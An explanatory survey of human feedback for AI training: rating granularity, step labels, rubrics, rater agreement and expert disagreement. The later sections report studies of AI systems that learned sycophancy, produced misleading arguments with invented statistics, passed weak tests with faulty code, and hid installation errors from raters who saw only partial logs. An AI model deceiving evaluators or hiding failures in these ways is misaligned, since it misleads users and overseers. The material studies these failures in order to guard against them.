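Comparisons and ratings can also be combined. Zhao and colleagues used comparisons to rank the paintings and ratings to place that ranking on the 1-to-5 scale. In each group, they picked a few paintings whose ratings the experts closely agreed on and kept those near their rated scores, while the comparisons determined the positions of the rest. A developer could do the same at lower cost by collecting quick ratings for every answer and comparing only those whose ratings are too close to separate.

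## Judging single steps, whole answers and long tasks

With any feedback format, developers have to decide how much each judgement should cover. A rater could judge one frame of a video or the whole clip, or one line of a proof or the whole proof. Small pieces are quick to judge, but the rater may not see what came before them or what they were for. A large piece gives the rater more context, but the developer gets only one verdict and has to work out which part led to it.

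### Single frames, short clips and whole runs

Christiano and colleagues found that raters compared clips of one or two seconds almost as quickly as single frames, and that training with single frames would have taken considerably more comparisons to get the same results. They tested the training benefit only on simulated robots, using a program that knew the true rewards instead of human raters. The clips' advantage in that test therefore came from showing more behaviour, not from being easier for people to understand.

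People also seem to need context. In Atari games, raters often found longer clips easier to compare. Even clips of one or two seconds may be too short for some games. A system trained with human feedback never learned to beat the first level of Qbert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.

The reward model learned more from each clip when clips were longer, but less per frame. With very short clips, raters spent most of their time working out what was going on. Beyond a certain length, rating time grew roughly in proportion to clip length, and the researchers chose the shortest length for which this was true. Rating text also takes some initial time, because a rater has to read the question before judging even one sentence of the answer.

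Earlier researchers had asked people to compare whole runs of behaviour. Christiano and colleagues collected about 100 times as many comparisons in less than ten times as many hours, so each comparison took less than a tenth of the time.

### Checking the answer or checking each step

A written solution to a maths problem is already divided into steps. A developer can train a system on whether the final answer is right, which is called *outcome supervision*, or on whether each step is right, which is called *process supervision*. A program can often check the final answer, but judging the steps usually takes a person. A step label is a kind of action judgement, because the rater judges whether the step is sound given the steps before it.

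*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two on school maths problems. Raters saw the problem, a correct worked solution and the system's solution, and marked the first step that contained a major mistake. The researchers then labelled the steps before the mistake as correct and the rest as incorrect, which gave them 9,856 step labels from 1,560 solutions. This also meant they didn't have to decide whether a valid calculation counts as correct when it starts from a wrong number.

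To qualify as raters, candidates had to locate the mistake in at least three of four test solutions, and only 21 of 91 did. The researchers later dropped four of the 21 for disagreeing too often with the others, which removed a fifth of the training data. The remaining raters agreed on the first mistake 92% of the time, with a kappa of 0.915. These figures are slightly too high, because the researchers calculated them on the same solutions they had used to decide whom to drop.

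Raters agreed much less about solutions that reached the right answer. When they judged whether all the reasoning was sound, they agreed 87% of the time, but kappa was only 0.34 because most of these solutions were sound. For the best system, at least one of the two raters found a mistake in 6.8% of solutions, but they never both found one in the same solution. Averaged over the ten systems in the study, at least one rater found a mistake in 13.6% of solutions and both did in 2.4%.

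A rater who sees a wrong final answer knows there is a mistake to find and can keep looking, but if the answer is right, the rater has to decide whether an odd sentence counts as a mistake. One solution included the claim that there are "2 days in a day" but still reached the right number of face masks. In another solution, which the researchers considered correct, a rater seems to have marked a blank line as the mistake.

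#### What the systems learned

Process supervision made little difference to the final answers. A system trained on complete worked solutions got 22.3% of the answers wrong, compared with 23.5% for one trained only on final answers. But among the problems they answered correctly, the system trained on worked solutions made reasoning mistakes 11.4% of the time, compared with 19.8% for the other.

Uesato and colleagues also trained reward models to pick the best of 96 solutions to each problem. A model trained on step labels reduced the 11.4% to 3.5%, and one trained only on final answers reduced it to 4.4%. The raters disagreed so often that this gap is little evidence of a real difference between the two models.

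The model trained on final answers had apparently learned to check steps anyway. Its predictions matched the step labels 85% of the time, but the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. The researchers suspect that recognising a correct step is easier for a model than working out the answer. They warn that this may not hold outside maths, where faulty reasoning can be more useful for getting a good result. For example, an assistant might raise its users' reported satisfaction by manipulating them.

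### A larger set of human step labels

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected far more labels, on harder problems. Their dataset, PRM800K, contains about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to competition maths problems. Raters marked each step positive, negative or neutral and stopped at the first negative one. Most of the solutions had wrong final answers, because the researchers chose wrong solutions that their current reward model rated highly.

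The paper describes the neutral label in two ways. The main text reserves it for ambiguous steps, such as a valid step that is a poor suggestion. The appendix applies it to any correct, easily checked step that does not bring the solution closer. Under the appendix's description, raters have to judge progress as well as correctness, so two raters could agree that a step is correct but disagree about whether it helps. The researchers could decide later how to treat neutral labels, and got the best results by counting them as positive.

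Before labelling most of the data, raters had to match the researchers' answers on at least 75% of 30 test questions. The researchers kept mixing test questions into the data and removed raters whose work got worse. The 75% pass mark doesn't measure how accurate the finished labels are.

Lightman and colleagues then used a reward model trained on these labels to pick the best of many solutions to each test problem, and its pick was correct for 78.2% of them. On questions from recent exams in maths, physics and chemistry, it was right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on final answers. The two models were trained on different solutions, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of labelling steps.

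To compare the two kinds of label fairly, the researchers used their large reward model to label identical sets of solutions both ways. Step labels again worked better at every dataset size. The researchers think Uesato and colleagues found little difference in final answers because they used far fewer labels. Since a model gave all the labels in this comparison, the result shows that knowing where a mistake lies is useful, but it doesn't show that people locate mistakes accurately.

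### How errors in step labels add up

Suppose a solution has ten steps, a rater labels each one correctly 95% of the time, and the errors are independent. The chance that all ten labels are right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. To get all ten right 95% of the time, the rater would need to be about 99.5% accurate on each step.

If a rater mislabels one step in 20 at random, a developer can still use the labels to train a reward model on thousands of solutions. But the same rater would wrongly report a mistake in 40% of sound ten-step solutions, which is too many for a developer who needs to know whether one particular solution is sound.

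Checking the final answer takes only one judgement, but it misses faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right result. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured how often this happens by having people with doctoral-level training in maths find the first mistake in solutions from 12 language models.

| Source of problems | Right answers with faulty reasoning | First three experts agreed, faulty solutions | First three experts agreed, sound solutions |
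|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 3.5% | 66.7% | 95.9% |
| MATH (competitions) | 18.8% | 59.4% | 91.9% |
| OlympiadBench | 32.2% | 52.8% | 85.0% |
| Omni-MATH | 51.8% | 47.8% | 80.1% |

On the school problems, a final-answer check is hard to improve on. Of 1,000 solutions with right answers, about 35 contain a mistake. These solutions have about five steps, so a rater who is 95% accurate on each step would wrongly find fault with about 218 of the sound ones. Real raters seem to be more careful, since those in the Uesato study found fault with only about 8% of such solutions in total. On the hardest set, a final-answer check would pass about 518 solutions with faulty reasoning for every 1,000 with right answers.

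The solutions came from models available in 2024, and stronger models may make fewer such mistakes. Uesato and colleagues assumed that wrong steps in maths rarely lead to right answers. In the table, this holds for school problems but not for the hardest ones.

#### How often experts find the same mistake

The last two columns of the table overstate how consistent the experts were. When the first three disagreed, Zheng and colleagues added a fourth and then a fifth, and discarded the solution if no three agreed. They discarded about 30% of solutions, and the percentages leave these out. With the discarded solutions included, the first three experts agreed on a little under half of all solutions. This is still far better than chance, because the first mistake could be in any of the six to nine steps of a typical solution.

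At first the experts had only the problem and the solution they were judging, and they hesitated whenever they weren't sure how to solve the problem themselves. The researchers then gave them a correct solution to refer to. Lightman and colleagues had chosen to give raters only the final answer, because a worked solution might bias them towards one way of solving the problem.

*LSR-Ben* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extended the task to science and logic. Three annotators labelled each solution, and all three agreed on between 72% and 92% of solutions, depending on the subject. These figures are not directly comparable with those for maths, because the researchers appear to have counted agreement after annotators who disagreed had seen one another's labels and reasons and had two rounds in which to change their minds. An annotator who gives in to a confident colleague during these rounds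 raises agreement just as much as one who notices a real error. The researchers also discarded about 15% of solutions.

### What replaced human step labels

People are slow and expensive at this work, so developers have looked for ways to automate it. A common one is *Monte Carlo estimation*, in which a language model completes the solution several times from a given step. The step's score is the share of completions that reach the right answer, so if eight out of ten do, the step scores 0.8.

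*SCAN* (2025) explains why such labels are noisy. The labels measure whether a particular model can reach the right answer from a given step, not whether the step itself is right. A correct step may score 0 because the model can't complete a difficult solution, and a wrong step may score 1 because the model later corrects the error. In the terms used earlier, the label is an estimate of value, and it depends on the model that continues from the step, just as the value of the van's position depends on the driver.

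*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) reports that these estimates match human labels poorly regardless of the model's ability or the number of completions. Correcting the estimated labels during training improved the detection of wrong steps by up to 27 percentage points. Zheng and colleagues found that a reward model trained on PRM800K's human labels located mistakes better than existing open models, several of which had learned from estimated labels. The models differed in other ways, but the result suggests that human labels were useful despite their errors.

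Where formal tools apply, they avoid both human error and guesswork. *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (2025) uses a program called Z3 to check whether each step of a logical argument follows from the earlier ones. This requires translating each step into formal language, which is practical for logic and some maths but not for most advice or writing.

Developers also use language models as labellers. *AudioProcessBench* (2026), which covers reasoning about sound recordings, uses two models to label every step, and their agreement determines how people review the example. The models come from different companies to make shared mistakes less likely. As with human raters, though, comparing labels can't expose a mistake that both models make.

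#### Steps that are neither right nor wrong

Many steps outside maths have no clear right answer. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that it is often unclear whether a single action by an AI agent is correct, so developers estimate this from eventual results. They could also ask an overseer how useful the action is likely to be, as in MONA.

*PRO-Step* (2026) shows that agreement on labels can depend heavily on the kind of step. It studies systems that search for documents and reason about them before answering a question. A language model labelled the steps, and the research team labelled 50 examples by the same criteria and agreed with it 84% of the time. In a separate audit by a stronger model, kappa was 0.82 for steps that gave an answer, 0.52 for searches and 0.12 for intermediate reasoning. Labelling a reasoning step meant deciding whether it added new and useful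 information, which the paper describes as inherently subjective.

The audit compared two models, so people might disagree more or less than this. But step labels can be close to random for one kind of step without the overall agreement rate showing it.

### Marking errors in a text

Essays and translations rarely divide into steps that are simply right or wrong, so raters can instead highlight the words that contain an error. In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a widely used scheme for translation, raters mark each error with its type and severity, and these marks determine the score. Developers can use similar marks as feedback on chatbot answers, penalizing a sentence that contains a false claim without penalizing the rest of the answer.

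Agreement on highlighted words depends on how a researcher counts it. Suppose a 100-word answer gives the wrong dose of a medicine. One rater highlights the two words of the dose, and another highlights the five-word phrase around it. They agree completely if the standard is finding the same error, but not at all if the highlights have to match exactly. If the researcher compares the highlights word by word, the raters agree on 97 of the 100 words, but 95 of those are words neither rater marked, and kappa is only 0.56. An agreement rate for error marking therefore means little unless the researcher reports how the marks were matched.

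Highlighting also works badly for omissions. If an answer fails to mention a dangerous side effect, there are no words to highlight, so raters may mark different sentences or none. Seeing a second answer can help a rater notice what is missing. This may be one reason people agreed more when they marked two translations side by side in the study that Zhao and colleagues cite.

### Comparing work that takes hours

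AI agents now produce legal memos, spreadsheets and designs that would take a professional most of a day. Nobody can judge such work in a few seconds. For *GDPval*, OpenAI's test of such tasks, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) recruited professionals from 44 occupations. These professionals had an average of 14 years of experience, and the tasks took a professional about seven hours on average.

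Other experts in each occupation received the request and its reference files, and ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work. Each comparison took over an hour. For their main results, the researchers collected nine comparisons per system on each of 220 tasks, or at least 1,980 hours of expert time for every system.

The paper reports 71% agreement between experts, a figure that includes partial agreement. The researchers scored a loss to the human professional's work as 0, a tie as 0.5 and a win as 1, and defined agreement as 1 minus the gap between two experts' scores. Two experts therefore half agree when one calls a tie and the other picks a winner. The experts could have given identical verdicts anywhere from 42% to 71% of the time.

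Krippendorff's alpha can handle ordered scores, although Patwardhan and colleagues considered statistics like it less suitable for them. The published average gap between two experts' verdicts, 0.29, limits how high alpha can be. The average gap between verdicts picked at random cannot exceed 0.5, so if alpha measures disagreement by the size of the gap, it is at most 1 − 0.29 / 0.5, or about 0.42. The usual version squares the gaps, which gives less weight to disagreements involving a tie, and is at most about 0.59. The experts therefore agreed moderately at best, even after spending an hour on each comparison.

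Some of this disagreement probably reflects different priorities. The experts judged style, layout and relevance as well as accuracy. Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on appearance and GPT-5 on accuracy, so an expert who cares most about presentation could reasonably rank them differently from one who cares most about accuracy. The experts may also have recognised some systems from their output, since Grok occasionally called itself Grok. Agreement was highest for the weaker systems, whose work was easier to tell apart from a professional's.

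An automated grader reached 66% agreement with the experts on the same measure, close to the experts' 71% agreement with each other. But because the experts agree only moderately, a grader can come that close and still make different mistakes from theirs.

### What a rubric adds

A *rubric* divides the judgement of a long piece of work into separate criteria, such as whether a budget includes tax or a report names its sources. In *MKA* (2026), a test of AI agents on professional tasks, human raters gave the same pass or fail verdict on criteria like these 99.8% of the time. The paper attributes this agreement to criteria that specify facts to check, such as a calculated value, an allowed margin of error or a required field.

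This 99.8% and the 71% for whole pieces of work come from raters answering different questions about different tasks, so the gap between them doesn't show that rubrics solve the problem of disagreement. Two people can agree that a report contains all the required fields and still disagree about which of two reports they would send to a client. Small disagreements also add up over a long rubric, as they do over the steps of a solution. At 99.8% agreement per criterion, two raters would give identical verdicts on all of 20 independent criteria about 96% of the time.

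Agreement falls when the criteria require interpretation. In *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (2026), pairs of experts scored whole conversations for skill in resolving conflict and managing projects. Their agreement (kappa) was between 0.45 and 0.64, even after they had practised together several times to align their standards.

The wording of a criterion can make a vague quality easier to check. *LH-Bench* (2026) gives an example from agents that turn a visual design into a working web page. Judges may differ on whether an agent "demonstrated good planning", but anyone can see from the record whether it created a file of shared design settings before it built the parts of the page. The second criterion is more reliable, but it is valid only if creating that file first is a sign of good planning. An agent trained on this criterion could also learn to create the file and never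 use it.

#### Rubrics for automated graders

Most recent work on rubrics measures how well AI graders use them. *RubricsTree* (2026) compared graders of health advice with six medical experts. The correlation between a grader's scores and the experts' rose from 0.291 with general principles to 0.876 with detailed rubrics, where 1 is perfect consistency. With the rubrics, agreement on single criteria (kappa) ranged from 0.657 for explanations to 1.000 for health data. It improved most for action plans, from 0.364 to 0.806.

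In *FinProBench* (2026), four AI judges agreed well on criteria for financial documents, with a kappa of 0.76. This shows that the wording was clear enough for the models to apply consistently, but not that financial professionals would reach the same verdicts. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) compares its AI grader with people and reports 96.9% agreement on rubric items. However, the people had already settled their disagreements with each other, so the figure does not reflect how often they initially differed.

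#### Who decides what goes in

People also disagree about which criteria to use. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), people independently wrote rubrics for the same business cases. The rubrics had 10.7 criteria on average, and any two differed in length by an average of 3.6 criteria. Length is a crude measure of disagreement, since two rubrics with ten criteria each could have none in common. If a developer uses only one person's rubric, every rater applies that person's priorities and the disagreement no longer appears in the data.

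A rubric can also miss problems that appear only when someone reads the whole work. A business report might contain a sound market analysis, a clear recommendation and a full budget, and pass all three criteria, although the budget pays for a different plan from the one it recommends. Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, therefore combine three scores between 0 and 1:

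R = (s_r + s_c + α s_g) / (2 + α)

Here s_r is the rubric score, s_c is the share of strict requirements (such as a word limit) that are met, according to a program, s_g is a score for the work as a whole, and α sets how much that overall score counts. If the business report scores 0.9 on the rubric, 1 on the strict requirements and 0.2 overall, its combined score is 0.7 with α = 1, compared with 0.95 without the overall score.

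With this combination, one language model's score on a standard test of judging answers rose from 80.0 to 85.1. Language models wrote the rubrics and gave both the rubric and overall scores, so the result does not show whether human raters would gain as much. A developer could test this by having experts score each criterion and then, separately, the whole work, and examining the cases where the criterion scores and the overall score differ.

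## Errors that raters share, and what expertise and assistance change

Several experts can apply the same rubric to a report, agree on every score and all miss the same false claim. Comparing their ratings will not reveal the mistake. Training on those ratings can then make such errors more common, because a system learns to produce whatever its raters approve of. People tend to favour answers that are long, sound confident or agree with the user, sometimes over more accurate ones.

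### Why a shared error does more damage than noise

Adding raters cancels random errors, but it also makes the majority more likely to choose the wrong answer when most raters share the same error. Suppose 15 raters compare a correct answer with a wrong one. If each picks the correct answer 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority picks it 95% of the time. If the wrong answer is so fluent that each rater picks the correct one only 30% of the time, the majority picks the correct one only 5% of the time.

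Random errors tend to average out when a reward model is trained on many comparisons, but more data only helps the model learn more precisely the errors that raters share.

Training then favours the highest-scoring answers. Suppose 5% of a chatbot's answers contain a confident mistake, and the reward model scores these above every correct answer. If the developer generates 16 answers to each question and keeps the highest-scoring one, that answer will contain a mistake whenever any of the 16 does. This happens 56% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁶), or 96% of the time with 64 answers. An error that affects a small part of the feedback can therefore affect most of what the trained system produces.

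Random noise can also do harm. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) cites simulations in which even a little noise badly degraded reward models. A model with limited data can fit noise as if it were a pattern, and training can exploit that too. Developers can reduce noise by collecting more judgements, but this doesn't reduce errors that raters share.

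### Confident and long answers

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested whether a confident tone hides mistakes. The researchers gave language models different instructions about tone, and crowdworkers marked errors in the answers without seeing these instructions. The researchers also checked 300 answers themselves to estimate the true error rates.

| Instruction to the model | Factual errors, according to crowdworkers | Factual errors, according to the researchers |
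|---|---|---|
| Be cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers reported the fewest errors in the authoritative answers and the most in the cautious ones, the reverse of what the researchers found. The cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong.

The researchers' percentages are rough. The 300 answers covered five kinds of instruction, including two about simple and complex language, so each kind had only about 60 answers. The researchers also acknowledge that their own labels may be biased.

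Access to sources did not prevent these errors. The instructions asked crowdworkers to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but they earned £0.60 per pair of answers. At the reported median of just over £13 an hour, that works out to less than three minutes per pair.

The level of agreement between the crowdworkers gave little sign of the errors they shared. In an earlier experiment with similar answers, their agreement on factual errors was 0.64 on a scale that corrects for chance, a level that Hosking and colleagues describe as good.

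Crowdworkers also struggled to judge facts separately from other qualities. When the researchers showed them an answer to a different question, which was irrelevant but no less accurate, they marked it as containing more factual errors. A separate group gave overall scores from 1 to 5, and factual errors lowered those scores much less than refusals to answer did.

People also preferred longer answers, up to the point where repetition became a problem. A longer answer may be more useful, so this preference isn't necessarily a mistake, but a system can learn to write longer answers that are no more useful. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, describe an earlier system that was trained on upvotes from the Stack Exchange websites and learned to write longer answers of lower quality.

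These experiments used models from 2023 or earlier. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), a qualitative study, found similar habits. Its evaluators relied on length and the number of references, and sometimes rewarded the fluency and apparent completeness that helped hide errors. The study does not measure how often this happens.

### Agreement with the user

*Sycophancy* is a system's tendency to seek approval in unwanted ways, for example by agreeing with a user's false belief. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for its source in 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, the early dataset mentioned above. They used GPT-4 to compare the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful and which better matched the user's beliefs, then estimated how each feature affected people's choices with the other features held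 constant.

Whether an answer matched the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer people chose, though no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. People also favoured truthful answers.

In another experiment, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions. For each one, five crowdworkers chose between a persuasive answer that agreed with it and a truthful answer that explained why it was wrong. They usually preferred the truthful answer, but less often when the misconception was harder to recognise.

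The crowdworkers were not the users who held these beliefs, so the false answers were not flattering them. They could not look anything up, and some presumably did not know which answer was true. The test was also harder than ordinary rating because the researchers used a reward model to pick the most appealing of 4,096 false answers.

The researchers then measured what this kind of error does in training. They told a model to agree with users' misconceptions, generated 4,096 answers to each question and kept the one scored highest by the reward model used to train Claude 2. For the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the chosen answers still agreed with the user. With a judge that always preferred the truth, the figure was about 25%, presumably because none of the generated answers to some questions were truthful. The reward model's errors account for the difference of about 50 points,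 but they may not all come from people, since its training data also included judgements by AI systems.

#### Newer evidence on agreement

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to grade how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid, since agreeing with someone who is right is not a fault. They examined HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena (where users vote on answers to their own questions) and Community Alignment (which has raters from five countries).

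The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often raters preferred the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one. Ties were the most common result in all three datasets.

| Dataset | All comparisons | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

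Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that people's preference for agreement is weak and mostly appears where agreeing is appropriate. This conclusion fits HH-RLHF better than Chatbot Arena, where the preference was strongest for invalid claims about moral and personal matters. For example, a user who describes a quarrel with a friend may want support even when they were in the wrong.

The results qualify the simple explanation that raters teach chatbots to flatter people. But rewarding even appropriate agreement could teach a system to agree with false claims, if most users' claims in the training data are valid and the system learns that agreement in general earns reward. The grading also relies on a language model to judge what is valid, although its judgments matched the majority of three researchers on 92% of 299 test examples.

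### Training that makes wrong answers more convincing

Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF makes a system's mistakes harder for people to notice. In one task, a language model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right, with access to the passage. In the other task, a model wrote a program, and evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether it worked, during which they could run it and write tests.

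The 35 evaluators for the reading task were native English speakers with relevant experience, and the ten for the programming task were students who knew Python. They earned more for correct verdicts. For each task, they judged answers that models gave to 250 questions before and after RLHF, without knowing which model wrote each answer. The table covers questions that both models got wrong.

| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | Wrong answers approved after RLHF |
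|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely improved the models' accuracy, but people approved their answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often. With the first kind of reward, evaluators misjudged 58.5% of all the reading answers, which is worse than chance.

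Lack of effort does not explain this. Evaluators used the full three minutes in the reading task before and after RLHF, and in the programming task they spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests. But after RLHF, some of the model's arguments contained convincing invented statistics, and others were more consistent. Its programs were also harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, which the faulty programs often passed.

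The researchers also trained models directly on whether their answers were correct. These models became more accurate, and their mistakes misled people far less often. The harm therefore came mainly from flaws in the reward, not from reinforcement learning itself.

The experiment used small models from 2023, so the percentages may not apply to current systems. In the programming task, the researchers based the reward on the two easiest tests instead of human verdicts, after seeing that evaluators mostly wrote simple tests themselves. Results on those two tests correlated with people's verdicts almost as well as the verdicts correlated with each other (0.59 versus 0.63).

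The time limit made evaluators rely heavily on the model's argument, because the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (word fragments) and most people would need about 15 minutes to read one. The results are strong evidence about people who cannot check everything, but less so about people who can.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

Raters with plenty of time can still make mistakes if they can't see all of the system's work. For example, someone who asks an AI agent to install software may see only a short log. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what systems learn from RLHF in such cases.

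Let G(s) be the true total reward for a sequence of events s. The rater sees only an observation O(s), such as the log, and has to guess what happened. If B gives the probability that the rater assigns to each possible sequence s′, the rater's estimate is

G_obs(s) = E_{s′ ∼ B(· | O(s))} [G(s′)]

Ordinary RLHF assumes that the rater saw everything. If the rater saw only part of what happened, RLHF trains the system to maximise how good its behaviour looks to the rater (G_obs) instead of how good it actually is (G). With perfect training, the system does whatever looks best to the rater.

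Suppose an installation works half the time. A success is worth 6, a failure with a visible error message is worth −5, and a failure with a hidden one is worth −6 because it is harder to fix. Doing nothing is worth 0. Whenever the installation succeeds, the log shows it, but if the log is empty, the rater can't tell whether the agent did nothing or hid a failure. A trusting rater thinks the chance of a hidden failure is 10%, and a suspicious rater thinks it is 90%.

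| What the agent does | True value | Trusting rater's estimate | Suspicious rater's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tries to install and shows errors | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Tries to install and hides errors | 0 | 2.7 | 0.3 |
| Does nothing | 0 | −0.6 | −5.4 |

A system trained on the trusting rater's feedback learns to hide errors. Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*. The system looks better to the rater than the best possible behaviour would, and the rater overestimates it more than they would overestimate that behaviour. The definition does not require intent to deceive.

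In this example a suspicious rater gets the right result, but suspicion can cause *overjustification*, in which the system performs worse to stop the rater from underestimating it. Suppose a successful installation normally leaves the log empty, and the rater assumes that an empty log means the agent did nothing. The agent then learns to produce a long log that the rater would rather not read. The researchers compare this to a doctoral student who spends a whole meeting describing last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

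They prove that one of these two problems must appear if what happens fully determines what the rater sees and the behaviour that looks best is not the best. Careful, consistent raters cannot avoid this, because the theorem already assumes that raters have stable beliefs and choose according to them, with only the random variation of the logistic formula.

A learning system could instead take account of what the rater saw and believed. This produced the best behaviour in three of four small simulations where ordinary RLHF failed. In the fourth, the rater's choices did not contain enough information, because the log of a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent would have hidden an error. The system therefore cannot infer separately from those choices how bad hiding errors is. The method also requires knowing the rater's beliefs, which are hard to measure and differ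 between people. All the raters in these tests were simulated.

### Whether experts solve the problem

Experts should notice more factual mistakes, but they may disagree about what a good answer is. Jafari and colleagues asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 chatbot responses to invented messages about mental health, including some about suicide and psychosis. The responses came from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2. The psychiatrists practised together for 90 minutes, then independently scored each response from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, such as empathy and potential harm.

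The researchers measured agreement with the *intraclass correlation*, which estimates how much of the variation in ratings comes from real differences between the responses. For a single psychiatrist's ratings, it ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 depending on the quality being rated, and the researchers treat anything below 0.40 as poor. Averaging the three psychiatrists' ratings raised the range to 0.223–0.556.

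The psychiatrists were closer together than these figures suggest. Their scores typically differed from their shared average by about half a point. If most responses are similar in quality, even small disagreements produce a low intraclass correlation. But a developer still learns little from one psychiatrist's score about which response is better.

#### Error or different principles

Agreement was lowest on whether a response made the chatbot's limits clear. One psychiatrist, Expert C, gave 92% of responses a 2. In an interview, Expert C said that a high score required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. Expert A, whose average score was 3.8, considered it enough to suggest professional help without claiming to provide therapy. Each expert applied their own rule fairly consistently.

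Krippendorff's alpha for this quality was −0.203, which the researchers take to mean that when one psychiatrist scored high, the others scored low. But alpha can also be negative when one rater consistently scores lower than another. If one rater gave every response a 4 and another gave every response a 2, alpha would be about −1, even though neither rated any response above another. Expert C's low scores can explain much of the result.

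The researchers argue that more practice would not resolve such disagreements, because someone would have to give up a reasonable professional view. That may be true of disagreement about what chatbots ought to say, but a rubric could separate that question from the rating. All three psychiatrists could probably agree on whether a response states that it comes from an AI. The developer would then have to decide openly whether to require that statement, instead of averaging a 4 and a 2 into a score that neither expert thinks is right.

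The interviews support the idea that the experts applied different principles, but nobody rated the same response twice, so the study cannot show how much of the disagreement was random. The paper is also inconsistent about its harm scale. The methods section presents 5 as the best score on every quality, while the results treat a high score as more harm. Expert C, whom the researchers describe as the most demanding, gave the highest scores on harm. If 5 is best, Expert C considered the responses less harmful than the other experts did.

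The researchers also report that disagreement was greatest on suicide and self-harm, but in their table, responses that might reinforce hallucinations are slightly higher, at 0.602 points from the average compared with 0.598 for suicide. Responses about attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) had the lowest figure, 0.461. The difference between suicide and ADHD was statistically significant but only about 0.14 points on the scale.

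#### Where experts agree

Trained raters can agree closely when they share a standard, as they did when looking for the first mistake in wrong solutions to school maths problems. Those raters also had a correct solution to compare with, which psychiatrists do not have when rating a conversation about suicide.

Agreement can vary just as much within one profession. Jafari and colleagues cite trials of the American psychiatric manual DSM-5, in which kappa between clinicians ranged from 0.20 to 0.78 depending on the diagnosis. Expertise helps most when a question has an answer that experts can check. When experts disagree about what the chatbot should do, hiring more of them shows more of the range of professional opinion but does not settle the question.

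### Time, sources and AI assistance

More time helps if raters can use it to find the answer. In the reading task used by Wen and colleagues, groups of three to five people with no time limit supplied the correct answers, so careful readers could answer questions that evaluators with three minutes often got wrong. However, unhurried feedback does not guarantee a safe reward model. The people whose judgements trained the first reward model for the reading task also had no time limit, and wrong answers still became much more convincing.

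A checklist is a simpler form of help. Hosking and colleagues found that people who first checked answers for specific errors gave overall scores that were more closely related to those errors. A checklist helps only with problems its writers thought to include.

Developers can also give raters an AI system that criticises the answer. Saunders and colleagues (2022) trained language models to point out flaws in summaries, and McAleese and colleagues (2024) did the same for code. In both cases, the critiques helped people find problems they would otherwise have missed. But a critique can describe a flaw that does not exist. Wen and colleagues note that, unlike most work on assisting raters, Saunders and colleagues tested their method on subtle, misleading errors.

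#### When the assistant is wrong

*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) examines how accurately people rate whether statements are factually correct when the AI is not very confident. In these cases, people working alone were right 69.3% of the time and the AI 60% of the time. When the AI was right, people who saw its reasoning and verdict were right about 86% of the time. Showing only search results, or a debate between two sides, made no difference. The researchers suggest that people may have ignored this help.

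The 86% figure covers only statements that the AI gets right, so it doesn't measure the overall benefit of assistance. If the AI is right on 60% of statements and people get 86% of those right, those statements contribute about 52 percentage points to their overall accuracy. To match the 69.3% they achieve alone, people would also have to be right on about 44% of the statements that the AI gets wrong. If they get fewer of those right, assistance lowers their overall accuracy.

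Developers can test whether people check an AI's work or copy it by planting errors in that work. In *EduPanel* (2026), 12 experts rated teaching videos, first alone and then with an AI's scores and reasons. The researchers had changed 26 of the AI's scores by at least two points. They warned the experts that the AI could be wrong but did not mention the planted errors.

An assistant may also miss the same errors as the system under review. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, inserted mistakes into good chatbot answers, for example by deleting the part of a database command that limits which records it removes. They asked a language model to repair the answers, with or without simulated user feedback about the problem. They also had the same model act as a judge and choose between two versions written by another model,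 only one of which fixed the mistake.

An AI judge chose correctly 87.7% of the time when it could fix the mistake without feedback, but only 72.2% of the time when it had needed feedback. This experiment tested AI judges, not people with AI assistance, but it suggests that an assistant will be least reliable on the mistakes that a similar system could not correct for itself, which are also the ones most likely to remain in that system's answers.

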